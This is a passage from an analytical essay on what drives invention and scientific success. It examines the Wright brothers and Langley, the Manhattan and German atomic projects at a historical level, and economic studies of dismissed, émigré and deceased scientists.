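| Wind of 14.8 mph instead of 17 | 121 lb |
| Lilienthal's 0.545 reduced to 0.363 | 81 lb |

The result is a third of the original prediction, which matches what Wright observed. His estimates were rough, so the close match is partly luck. *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, from an online museum, says that Lilienthal's tables turned out to be largely correct. This is compatible with the calculation above because, according to a letter held by the Otto Lilienthal Museum, Wright's later measurements agreed best with Lilienthal's at 10 degrees and above and differed at smaller angles. The Wrights had designed their glider for one of these smaller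 angles.

The better coefficient was already available. In a letter from Chicago of 12 October 1901, Chanute told Wright that different experimenters had found values from 0.0033 to 0.00492. The high values came from measurements in natural wind, and the low ones from swinging a plate through still air on a whirling arm, as Langley had done. The Wrights had read a book by Langley, who had roughly the right value, but they still used the wrong one for two years because they could not tell from the literature whom to believe. They later wrote that truth and error were "so intimately mixed as to be undistinguishable." This is a problem for any version of the record-and-test account that relies mainly on the records.

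### The wind tunnel and the machines of 1902 and 1903

Wilbur went home from the 1901 trials convinced that people would not fly in his lifetime. The brothers then built instruments to test small model wings, first a device on a bicycle and then two wind tunnels. The National Park Service says that they tested more than 200 surfaces in about two months, including the wing forms that Lilienthal and Langley had used. They systematically tabulated results for nearly 50 of these, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5. Long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones.

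The 1902 glider used these results. In September and October the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, several over 600 feet. Gliding also exposed faults that neither the tunnel nor the kite tests had shown. When they twisted the wings, the side at the steeper angle met more air resistance and slowed down, and the glider could turn the wrong way. A fixed tail fin made this worse, but a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting solved the problem.

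The Wrights needed propellers for the 1903 machine, but found that marine engineers had only rules of thumb for designing theirs. They weren't in a position to run a long series of propeller trials, so they spent months arguing out a theory that treats a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral. By their account, the first propellers they built from it turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the British-based inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved. Their mechanic, Charles Taylor, did the machine work on the engine, which was ready to test six weeks after they began designing it. It gave 12 horsepower, which delighted them, though they later learned that an engine of that size should have given more than twice as much.

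On 17 December the first flight lasted 12 seconds. The fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a 20-mile-an-hour wind.

### Langley's Aerodrome

In 1896 Langley's unmanned steam-driven model flew three-quarters of a mile. Two years later, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome*, he received $51,000 to build a machine that could carry a person (most accounts say $50,000). He had a capable assistant, Charles Manly, and an outside engine builder named Balzer, who agreed in December 1898 to supply an engine. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* quotes Manly's reports of repeated delays, and in June 1900 Manly could still neither accept nor reject the engine.

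The engine Langley eventually used was excellent. According to the Linda Hall Library, it produced 52 horsepower, and the whole aircraft weighed 750 pounds with its pilot. The Wrights allowed 750 to 800 pounds for theirs, so Langley had more than four times their power for a machine of about the same weight.

The airframe was much worse. Langley had scaled up the structure of his models, and Smithsonian Magazine quotes the explanation that the same design could not support itself at four times the size. If every dimension quadruples, the weight rises 64-fold but the cross-section of each spar only 16-fold. The Wrights had met a related problem as boys, when they built copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse.

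On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the Aerodrome with Manly aboard, and it fell straight into the river. The Air Force museum says the machine apparently caught on the catapult, while others blame its weak structure. Pilotfriend's *Samuel P. Langley and the Aerodrome*, a hobbyist's account, says that Langley's team could not find the cause but launched again on 8 December because winter was coming and the War Department was impatient. If that account is right, the team had learned very little from the first crash. The second launch ended the same way, and rescuers only just saved Manly.

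Maxim had a similar experience, spending £20,000 of his own money on a four-ton steam machine that rose two feet, broke a guard rail and never ran again. Large budgets evidently didn't make up for the lack of a controllable wing. But being poor was no advantage either, since plenty of poor inventors also failed.

The case is weaker evidence about cooperation than it first seems. Langley's project was well funded, but it involved far less cooperation than Airbus. A machine of this size was simple enough for two people to understand completely, so dividing the work had little benefit, and it caused problems when Langley drew up blueprints for workmen who then built something too weak. The Wrights also relied on other people's published designs, Chanute's advice and existing petrol-engine technology. Their success doesn't show that two people could build a machine with a hundred thousand parts.

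### Bradshaw's explanation

Gary Bradshaw and Marsha Lienert's *The Invention of the Airplane* compares the Wrights with the other inventors who had tried to build one. Of 39 craft that other inventors tested up to 1906, only four flew more than 300 feet. By 1905 the Wrights were flying 24 miles.

Bradshaw and Lienert think the inventors differed mainly in what they tested. Most built a whole aircraft, tried it, then altered it or started again. Bradshaw and Lienert list nine features an inventor could vary, such as the number of wings and the position of the tail, and count 12,960,000 possible combinations. Testing one combination gives little guidance about the rest. If a glider travels 80 feet, the reason might be its wings, its tail, the pilot or a gust of wind.

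The Wrights mostly worked on lift, control and thrust one at a time. Measuring lift in a wind tunnel isolates the performance of the wing. Working on each function separately also reduces the number of trials. If each function had 50 possible solutions, testing every complete aircraft would take 50 × 50 × 50, or 125,000, trials, while testing the solutions separately would take 150. In the later *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, Bradshaw adds that the Wrights knew in advance how much lift they needed, so they could stop once they had a wing that was good enough. They could also recognise failure. The 1901 glider was among the best anyone had flown, but they were unhappy with it because it fell short of their own figures.

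The saving depends on the functions being fairly independent, and they were not completely so. The rudder problem appeared only in free flight with the wings twisted. The propeller shafts passed a test in Dayton but cracked at Kitty Hawk under the engine's shocks. Some faults appear only in the complete machine, which is why Apollo's engineers tested whole rockets as well as parts.

Bradshaw and Lienert's explanation of the Wrights' success is persuasive but hard to prove. They reject teamwork, craftsmanship and an interest in gliding as explanations because other inventors had these too. They accept that the Wrights' focus on active control was unusual, but consider it too specific to explain everything. They mention the possibility that a combination of these factors mattered, but don't pursue it. Because only the Wrights used the method consistently, comparing teams can't fully separate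 the effect of the method from that of the brothers themselves.

### Whether good testing is itself ability

Someone who attributes the Wrights' success to intelligence can accept Bradshaw's analysis and still ask why only they worked this way. The English inventor George Cayley had separated lift from propulsion a century earlier, so the idea was available to everyone. Bradshaw and Lienert say nobody knows how the brothers came to their method. Those who credit intelligence can also cite the wind tunnel as evidence, because somebody had to see that lift was the problem and think of a way to measure it.

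The brothers' measurements showed a square plate receiving more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted all their predecessors. They worked out that, if this was true, a weathervane with two plates set at 80 degrees to each other could not point steadily into the wind. They built one, and it swung away as predicted. More generally, *Flying bicycles* (2005) argues that they were skilled reasoners, good at finding counterexamples and at using what they knew about wings to understand propellers.

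The opposite answer is that good testing takes a procedure and some care, both of which people can learn. Langley was an eminent scientist who had measured air pressure better than the sources the Wrights first trusted, so it is hard to argue that he lacked ability in the ordinary sense. In October 1901 Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute that Edward Huffaker, an experienced investigator whom Chanute had lent to that year's camp, had unusually good judgement in most things. But Huffaker left stopwatches uncovered on drifting sand, and his readings were always too favourable when Wright checked them. The Wrights' own notes from that summer were brief and had gaps, and on 26 September 1901 Wilbur wrote to Chanute asking to copy Huffaker's.

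The brothers also reasoned badly when they had no test to check their ideas against. Huffaker and another visitor, George Spratt, warned them that at small angles the point where the lift acts might move backwards along the wing instead of forwards. The Wrights thought their design had accounted for this. The 1901 glider was hard to control, but they accepted the explanation only after flying one wing alone as a kite and watching which way it pulled.

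Ability probably does affect how much a team learns from each test, as the weathervane illustrates. But the Wrights had the same ability when they built the disappointing glider of 1901 and the successful one of 1902. The main change in between was in their measurements. This is better evidence that testing mattered than the contrast with Langley, where so much else differed, though it can't show what two less able mechanics would have done after the failure of 1901.

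Other inventors did not need to repeat the work. Details of the Wright machine became widely available in 1906, and by 1909 several other inventors had built aircraft that could compete with it. A good record apparently let them use the results of tests they had not thought of themselves.

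## The Manhattan Project: concentrated talent and industrial production

Building an atomic bomb required far more people than the Wrights needed to build their aeroplane. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, employed several hundred thousand people, most of whom did not know what they were making. It is still probably the best case for the ability account, because many of the world's leading physicists worked on it and turned a recent laboratory discovery into a weapon within a few years.

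In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. The uranium bomb depended on uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the common form and almost as heavy, so separating the two takes a great deal of work. The other bomb material was plutonium, a newly discovered element that forms inside a nuclear reactor and that chemists can separate from the uranium around it.

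### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, roughly estimated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain an explosive chain reaction. The amount they calculated was small enough for an aircraft to carry. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, say the two apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days. Frisch and Peierls seriously underestimated the critical mass, but their physics was essentially right, and they gave officials something definite to act on.

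Frisch and Peierls saw that fast neutrons would work in a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235. Other excellent physicists missed this. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, thought that a bomb would need slow neutrons and that the reaction would shut itself off at a few thousand degrees. In May 1941 an American committee under Arthur Compton was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons, even though American scientists had had access to the British discussions.

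The memorandum reached the government quickly. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls's colleague Mark Oliphant passed it to Henry Tizard, who headed a committee on air warfare, and Tizard had the physicist George Thomson set up a new committee to investigate. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to be consultants. The committee reported in the summer of 1941. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* recounts that Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, asked Compton to look again at critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results.

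Two people therefore changed what two governments did, at almost no cost. It is less clear that they did so because they were cleverer than their rivals. Nobody would rank them far above Bohr, and Popp and colleagues note that the two had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the Germans who never made the calculation. They stood out in 1940 because they asked the right question and followed it through.

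Somebody else would probably have thought of a fast-neutron bomb without the memorandum. Ernest Lawrence, an American physicist, raised the idea in July 1941, at about the time of the British report, although the British work may have influenced him. If the memorandum saved a year, that year mattered a great deal to the war, because the first test came in July 1945, only weeks before Japan surrendered, but it had much less effect on whether anyone would ever build such a bomb.

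### The plutonium problem of 1944

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, at first expected to use a gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of material into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in a reactor spontaneously emitted too many neutrons for this design. The neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would waste most of its plutonium.

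The timing was bad because the government was already building the reactors that would make the plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State. By July 1944 the construction camp there housed 45,000 people.

The laboratory needed a way of bringing the plutonium together much faster. Since 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer and a small group had been working on one such method, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material from all sides at once. Squeezing it evenly was very hard, and many of his colleagues had doubted it could be done. In August 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised Los Alamos around the problem. He created one division for the physics of the implosion bomb and another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, for the explosives.

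The explosives division worked largely by repetition. Its staff cast and machined a charge, fired it, measured how evenly it had pushed, changed something and tried again. Kistiakowsky remembered using about a ton of explosive a day. Richard Rhodes counts more than 20,000 usable castings in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory's first test of a complete plutonium bomb succeeded on 16 July 1945, less than a year after the reorganisation.

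Each of the three accounts explains part of this. One measurement revealed the problem and thousands more helped solve it, which fits the record-and-test account. Oppenheimer could also move people between groups within weeks, which Langley could hardly have done with a small staff and an outside contractor. But the engineers had too little material to keep exploding complete bombs until one worked. According to Popp and colleagues, Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that separated uranium, had produced enough for only one bomb by mid-August 1945. The Americans dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the complete weapon. Calculation and tests of the parts had to replace full trials, so the physicists' ability mattered a great deal. A team that could only tinker would probably have failed with so few attempts.

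### Where the money and people went

The project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives this breakdown:

| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
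| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for five-sixths of the Manhattan Project's spending. Nearly three-quarters of the total went on plant, probably meaning construction and other one-off costs, so most of the money bought a system for making bombs and relatively little went on the first few bombs. Bohr had told the physicist Edward Teller that building a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory, and after seeing Los Alamos he reportedly said the Americans had done just that.

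The staffing was similarly lopsided. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos (Popp and colleagues say about 2,500). The peak figure leaves out everyone who had already left or had not yet joined. Construction at Hanford lost an average of 20% of its workers a month to illness, bad conditions, other jobs and dismissal. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that the project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250, although some people may have been hired twice.

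The Manhattan Project could survive losing a fifth of its builders every month only because it had divided the work into jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. One of the Oak Ridge plants had 4,800 people just operating its vacuum tanks. This was the same division of labour as in Kay's pin factory, on a much larger scale, and a few hundred talented physicists could not have done the work alone.

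According to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*, some of the physicists were at first convinced that they could do all the design and development and leave only the construction to engineers. A committee under Warren Lewis, a professor of chemical engineering, then considered how to handle production. Its members included Crawford Greenewalt of the chemical company DuPont, which became the main contractor at Hanford.

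Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, "but if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Each site's share of the budget therefore doesn't measure its share of the credit. Los Alamos took 4% of the money, but without it the uranium and plutonium produced at Oak Ridge and Hanford would not have been made into bombs.

### Paying for several methods at once

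In 1942 nobody could tell which method of separating uranium would work on an industrial scale, so the project's leaders backed several. Oak Ridge eventually had a plant that used magnets, one that pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, and a much smaller one that used differences in temperature. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, stopped work on a fourth method, the centrifuge, in late 1943.

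A simple calculation shows why this was reasonable. Suppose each of three methods has a 50% chance of working, the chances are independent, and it takes two years to find out. Building all three at once gives a probability of

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

that at least one works within two years. Trying them in turn gives the same 87.5%, but only after six years. On average, trying them in turn would require 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 plants instead of three. Parallel development therefore costs about 70% more on average, and saves up to four years. In peacetime that might well be a bad bargain. In a war against a country that might be building the same weapon, it was easy to justify.

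The plants' chances of success weren't independent, and the plants didn't compete as the calculation assumes. The porous-barrier plant, the most expensive, could not take in its first gas until January 1945 because the barriers were so hard to make. The magnetic plant started earlier but was extremely inefficient at first. The temperature plant could enrich uranium only slightly. Oak Ridge ended up running all three together, feeding material from one to another as each came into operation. Nobody had identified the best method in advance, and perhaps none of the three would have produced enough enriched uranium in time on its own.

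The project hedged in other ways too. It pursued uranium alongside plutonium, so after the 1944 finding it could still build a gun-type bomb with uranium. It had kept Neddermeyer's group working on implosion when few believed in the method. It also spent $27 million on heavy water in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, so the project never needed this backup.

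Centrifuges are now the most economical way to enrich uranium. Groves was probably still right to drop them, since Popp and colleagues attribute the centrifuge's later success to a materials programme that took many years. Hardly anyone in 1943, though, could have known how the methods would compare decades later. More foresight would have saved the project money and perhaps time, but even its able physicists lacked that foresight, and the government had enough money to proceed without it.

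### Germany's uranium project

In 1939, Germany became the first country to set up a military office for nuclear research. It could call on Hahn and on Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, count fewer than a hundred staff, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. Only one industrial company took part, to process uranium. The physicist Robert Döpel carried out Heisenberg's reactor experiments at Leipzig, with help from a technician and Döpel's wife, a lawyer.

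The German project cost about 10 million Reichsmarks over the whole war. Popp and de Klerk put that at a thousandth of American spending, which assumes five marks to the dollar. At the rate of 2.5 that Popp and colleagues use, it was one five-hundredth. Relative to the size of each economy, it was nearer one two-hundredth. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives a somewhat smaller budget and a looser figure of fewer than a thousand scientists. On any of these figures, the German project was not comparable to the American one.

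American and German reactor research was roughly level until mid-1942, when both sides ran experiments that produced more neutrons than they absorbed. After that, the Americans had far more material. Germany produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the entire war, while a single experimental reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes.

The American and German bomb programmes both had eminent physicists, but only the American one had huge factories. Comparing them does not isolate the effect of the factories, because talent differed too. Germany had driven out many of its scientists, and the Americans and British gained some of them. The comparison does count against a strong version of the ability account, which holds that physicists of Heisenberg's calibre would have found some way round the lack of factories.

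### Error, poverty or reluctance

Historians disagree about whether the Germans failed because they misunderstood the science or because they lacked the means. *The German Uranium Project* (Bethe, 2000) supports a qualified version of the first explanation. The British had interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, and the recordings show that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945. Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos, concludes that Heisenberg had not been working on a bomb.

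Mark Walker is more charitable about the science in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*. He thinks much of the confusion at Farm Hall came from the lack of detail in the first news of Hiroshima and from the Germans' desperate wish to believe that nobody had completely outdone them. A little over a week later, Heisenberg presented a better but still inaccurate calculation. He could evidently make progress once he knew that a bomb existed and had a strong reason to think about it.

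Walker has also argued that nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics in mid-1942 either. Reed (2025) firmly rejects this in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's book. The 1940 memorandum and the British and American reports of 1941 had covered critical mass, the size of the explosion and practical engineering, and the Germans had no equivalent documents. On this evidence, Reed seems to be right.

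In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got a high figure, which led the German army to choose heavy water for its reactors. Their measurement was probably correct, although many people, including Heisenberg and historians, blamed the result on poor science. Popp and colleagues report more recent findings that the measurement was accurate and that the problem was one of supply, because German graphite was less pure than American graphite.

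Wellerstein thinks Germany's failure to get anywhere near industrial production matters much more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. Melber, a historian quoted by DW, gives most weight to the loss of political support. Popp and colleagues in effect reply that support depended partly on the science, because without a memorandum like Frisch and Peierls's, German officials had no sound basis for committing large resources. On this view, the gap in the physics helps explain why Germany didn't build the factories.

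This is the best argument for the ability account in the German case, but it has limits. Popp and colleagues also think that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means whatever its scientists had understood, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely possible if a determined effort had begun by about mid-1940. Even a perfect memorandum would probably have led to failure. Germany could still afford a large project. It spent about two billion marks on the V-2 rocket, a burden on its economy comparable to that of the Manhattan Project on the American economy, and used some 60,000 concentration-camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

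A third explanation is that the scientists held back on purpose. At Farm Hall Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn didn't believe him, and the physicist Erich Bagge said it was absurd to claim this of all of them. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Popp and de Klerk defend a version of this explanation, mostly by pointing to what the scientists failed to do. The scientists did no work on plutonium and made no real attempt to get a reactor running. But people also neglect things because they think them hopeless or have other interests. In 2026 Popp and his co-authors were more cautious, saying of the scientists' motives that "we will never know."

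### The case against genius

Many people remember the project as a triumph of brilliant physicists, despite the importance of the factories. Wellerstein suggests that this is partly because scientific adventures make better stories than the construction of large factories. Secrecy also contributed. The government could safely publish the basic physics, which was widely known before Hiroshima, but the official accounts left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that had been so hard to get right. Readers therefore concluded that the physics was the difficult part.

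More generally, crediting genius tends to be circular, because people infer that someone was a genius from the achievement and then explain the achievement by the genius. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, said that a school test had put his IQ at only 125, and his admirers usually conclude that the test was flawed. Making the thousands of explosive castings also seems to have taken more persistence than inspiration. Later programmes that consciously imitated the Manhattan Project, including efforts on cancer and fusion power, also gathered very able people but mostly fell short of their original hopes.

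These objections have reasonable replies. Feynman finished among the top few in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for American undergraduates, which is independent evidence of his ability. Persistence works much better when somebody knows what to vary and what to measure. The later programmes may also have faced harder problems. Segrè remarked that all the plans would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two, and talent could not have changed those values. But this last reply somewhat weakens the case for crediting talent with the original success, because it makes good luck part of the explanation.

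The critics have no example of a project with factories like Oak Ridge and mediocre physicists. The closest case is the Soviet bomb project, which also had excellent physicists but got much of the American design from spies, so it did not have to solve every problem itself. It still had to build and run the plants, and by estimates that Wellerstein has seen, it needed about 600,000 people.

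## What happened to research when leading scientists were dismissed or died

The policy that drove many physicists out of Germany allows a cleaner test of how much talent matters than the race for the atomic bomb does. On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, a new law ordered the retirement of civil servants "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) cites a historian's count of more than 1,200 dismissed Jewish academics. Eminent scholars were not exempt. After annexing Austria in 1938, the government applied the same policy there.

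Some departments lost many of their scientists and others lost few or none. The scientists were dismissed for their ancestry or politics, so the losses were unrelated to the quality of the research, as a fair test of how much talent matters requires.

### Lost scientists and lost buildings

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the dismissals together with the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities. Departments lost scientists in the dismissals and buildings in the bombing, and the damage to a department's buildings depended largely on where the bombs fell. Because the two kinds of loss affected different departments to different degrees, Waldinger could estimate the effect of each.

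*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) reports that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and the reduction persisted. When a department lost 10% of its facilities, its output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of facilities would move it to about the 48th.

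This is good evidence against the idea that trained scientists are interchangeable. But losing a tenth of the staff is not equivalent to losing a tenth of the buildings, because a government can rebuild a laboratory from the old plans, while a leading physicist may have no available replacement, particularly if the previous government drove the candidates abroad. The result therefore partly measures how easily a university can replace staff and buildings. It may also depend on what was in the buildings. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes research in which scientists who lost specialised equipment to explosions, fires or floods suffered a substantial and persistent fall in output.

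The comparison also can't isolate ability, because a dismissed professor took away tacit knowledge, contacts and a reputation that attracted students as well.

### The colleagues who stayed

Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It tests whether scientists who kept their posts after 1933 did worse when their departments lost colleagues, as would be expected if great scientists make the people around them better. Waldinger found no evidence of this, even where the lost colleagues were very good. In another version of the paper, he adds that the quality of a department mattered a great deal for its PhD students, and that professors depended heavily on good co-authors, wherever they worked.

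Departments declined although the remaining professors carried on as before, and Moser and colleagues attribute the long decline to weaker appointments. For example, suppose a department has ten chemists, one of whom publishes six papers a year while the others publish two each, a total of 24. If the government dismisses the most productive chemist and the university appoints someone who publishes two, the department will produce 20 papers a year for as long as it makes ordinary appointments, even though the other nine still publish two each.

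However, the data on colleagues end in 1938, only five years after the first dismissals. Research takes time to publish, and a slow loss of ideas might not have shown by then.

### Twenty-six chemists in America

The arrival of the émigrés in the United States allows a test of the effect of gaining scientists rather than losing them. Moser and colleagues studied chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent, whereas the work of the refugee physicists at Los Alamos was often secret. They started with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The authorities dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

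The researchers then looked at the 166 categories of US patent in which at least one of the 535 chemists had patented between 1920 and 1970. Of the 535, at least one émigré had a patent in 60 of these categories, and only other German or Austrian chemists had patents in the remaining 106. The table gives the average number of patents by American inventors per category per year, excluding the émigrés' patents.

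| Categories | Before the dismissals | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents (60) | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Other German chemists only (106) | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The two changes differ by about 108 patents. Moser and colleagues put the difference at 75.4 patents, or 31% of the average in the comparison categories, after adjusting for foreign patenting, the age of each field and agreements between firms to pool patents.

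The émigrés may have chosen fields that were already about to grow. The researchers therefore made a second estimate from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. This gave an increase of 71%. They think the first estimate was too low because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. They may be right, but the second estimate applies only to fields that émigrés entered because dismissed chemists had already worked there, and the increase may have been different in other fields.

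Even the lower figure, an extra 75.4 patents in each of 60 categories, comes to about 4,500 a year, while the émigrés themselves received roughly ten a year at their peak. Some patents belong to several categories, so the true total is smaller, but 26 professors could hardly have caused all of it. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields also indicate where less prominent émigrés worked. They identify 34 younger German chemists who moved to the United States, and these were active in the same fields.

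The main statistical weakness is that the émigrés' fields were somewhat younger than the others and might have grown faster anyway. The gap between the two groups was fairly steady until 1933, which is some evidence against this. But when the researchers allowed each category to continue its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

The extra patents came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, and about three-quarters of these additional inventors had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Americans who had already patented in those fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent again. George Borjas and Kirk Doran had found something similar in mathematics. When mathematicians left the Soviet Union after its collapse, their new American colleagues published less, possibly because the arrivals competed with them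 for journal space and other resources.

This pattern fits the record-and-test account at least as well as it fits the ability account. The émigrés brought knowledge chemists had built up in Germany over decades, and new people entered the fields where that knowledge became available. Moser and colleagues describe the 71% estimate as a proxy for the effect of knowledge the chemists had acquired before they left. An equally clever chemist without German training might have attracted far fewer people to those fields.

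### When a star dies

Deaths remove scientists for less political reasons than dismissals do. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57, while still active in research. They excluded scientists who had been ill for a long time, because colleagues could have prepared for those deaths. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors on medical-school faculties and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent co-author had not died.

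After a star scientist died, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and their output did not recover. Excluding papers written with the star made the fall smaller but did not eliminate it.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Output fell more among those who worked on similar topics to the star, and among co-authors of the most cited stars. The loss of a partner in current projects is unlikely to be the main cause, since most co-authors had no current project with the star, and on average they had last published together about nine years earlier. Close and recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the others, and the difference could have been chance. The researchers also tested whether stars mattered because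 they could get people grants or introductions. Output fell no more among co-authors of stars with links to the government panels that review grants than among the rest.

This is probably the best evidence here that particular people matter. But it is an average, and it covers only collaborators with faculty posts at American medical schools. If other researchers took up the topics the collaborators dropped, science as a whole may have lost much less.

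### Outsiders move in

Two of the same researchers later looked at whole fields. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who had died, this time including those who had been ill. They defined 3,076 small subfields by collecting the articles most similar in content to each paper from a scientist's laboratory in the last five years of his or her life. They compared these with 31,142 subfields around scientists who were still alive.

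The star's collaborators published fewer articles in the subfield, as the earlier study would suggest. Everyone else published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version of Azoulay and colleagues' study. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, the subfields grew overall compared with the others.

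The researchers found little sign that star scientists had used their control of funding or journals to keep outsiders out of their fields. Outsiders mostly entered after the deaths of especially accomplished scientists, so the researchers think they had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators formed a close group or had influence over grants and journals.

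So a very able scientist may help some colleagues while discouraging others, and the second effect can be larger within a subfield. This doesn't mean that science is better off without its stars, because the count leaves out the papers the star would have written, and the fields the newcomers left may have shrunk. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to sciences that depend on very large teams, so it shouldn't simply be extended to the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

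### Who becomes an inventor

The leading scientists who were dismissed or died had already succeeded. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied how much ability matters before that point by linking Finnish conscripts' cognitive test scores to records of patents and family income. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, partly because they got more education. The relationship also held between brothers close in age, so family background alone doesn't explain it. Parental income still mattered, but much less once the researchers accounted for test scores and the parents' education.

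Surroundings appear to matter more in American data. Alexander Bell and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that children from the richest families were far more likely to become inventors than children from poorer ones. Early mathematics scores predicted who would invent, but a large gap remained between rich and poor children with similar scores. Children who moved at a young age to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, often in the same technology as the people around them. Among girls, only female inventors had this effect.

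General ability can't easily explain why a child would later patent in the same narrow technology as the neighbours, so knowledge, encouragement or contacts must have helped. These findings are compatible with the Finnish ones, since an able child may need to meet an inventor before that ability is much use for inventing.

Neither dataset shows how many inventions a country would gain if everyone scored higher. If a company has ten research posts and appoints the ten best candidates, test scores will predict who becomes an inventor even if the eleventh candidate would have invented just as much. An invention also doesn't have to be important to be patented.

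### Discoveries made more than once

Henrich and Muthukrishna use simultaneous discovery to argue against "Great Brain" theories. The argument is about a century old. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They took it as evidence that individuals are largely replaceable.

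The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one author because the other researchers stopped work when they heard that somebody had already succeeded. He still believed in genius, but he thought a great scientist was one who made a large number of discoveries that it would have taken many lesser scientists to make between them.

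The usual reply is that Newton, Leibniz, Darwin and Wallace were all extremely able. Their examples show that science could have done without any one of them, which is different from showing that it could have done without people like them. Suppose ten scientists are working on a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

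1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

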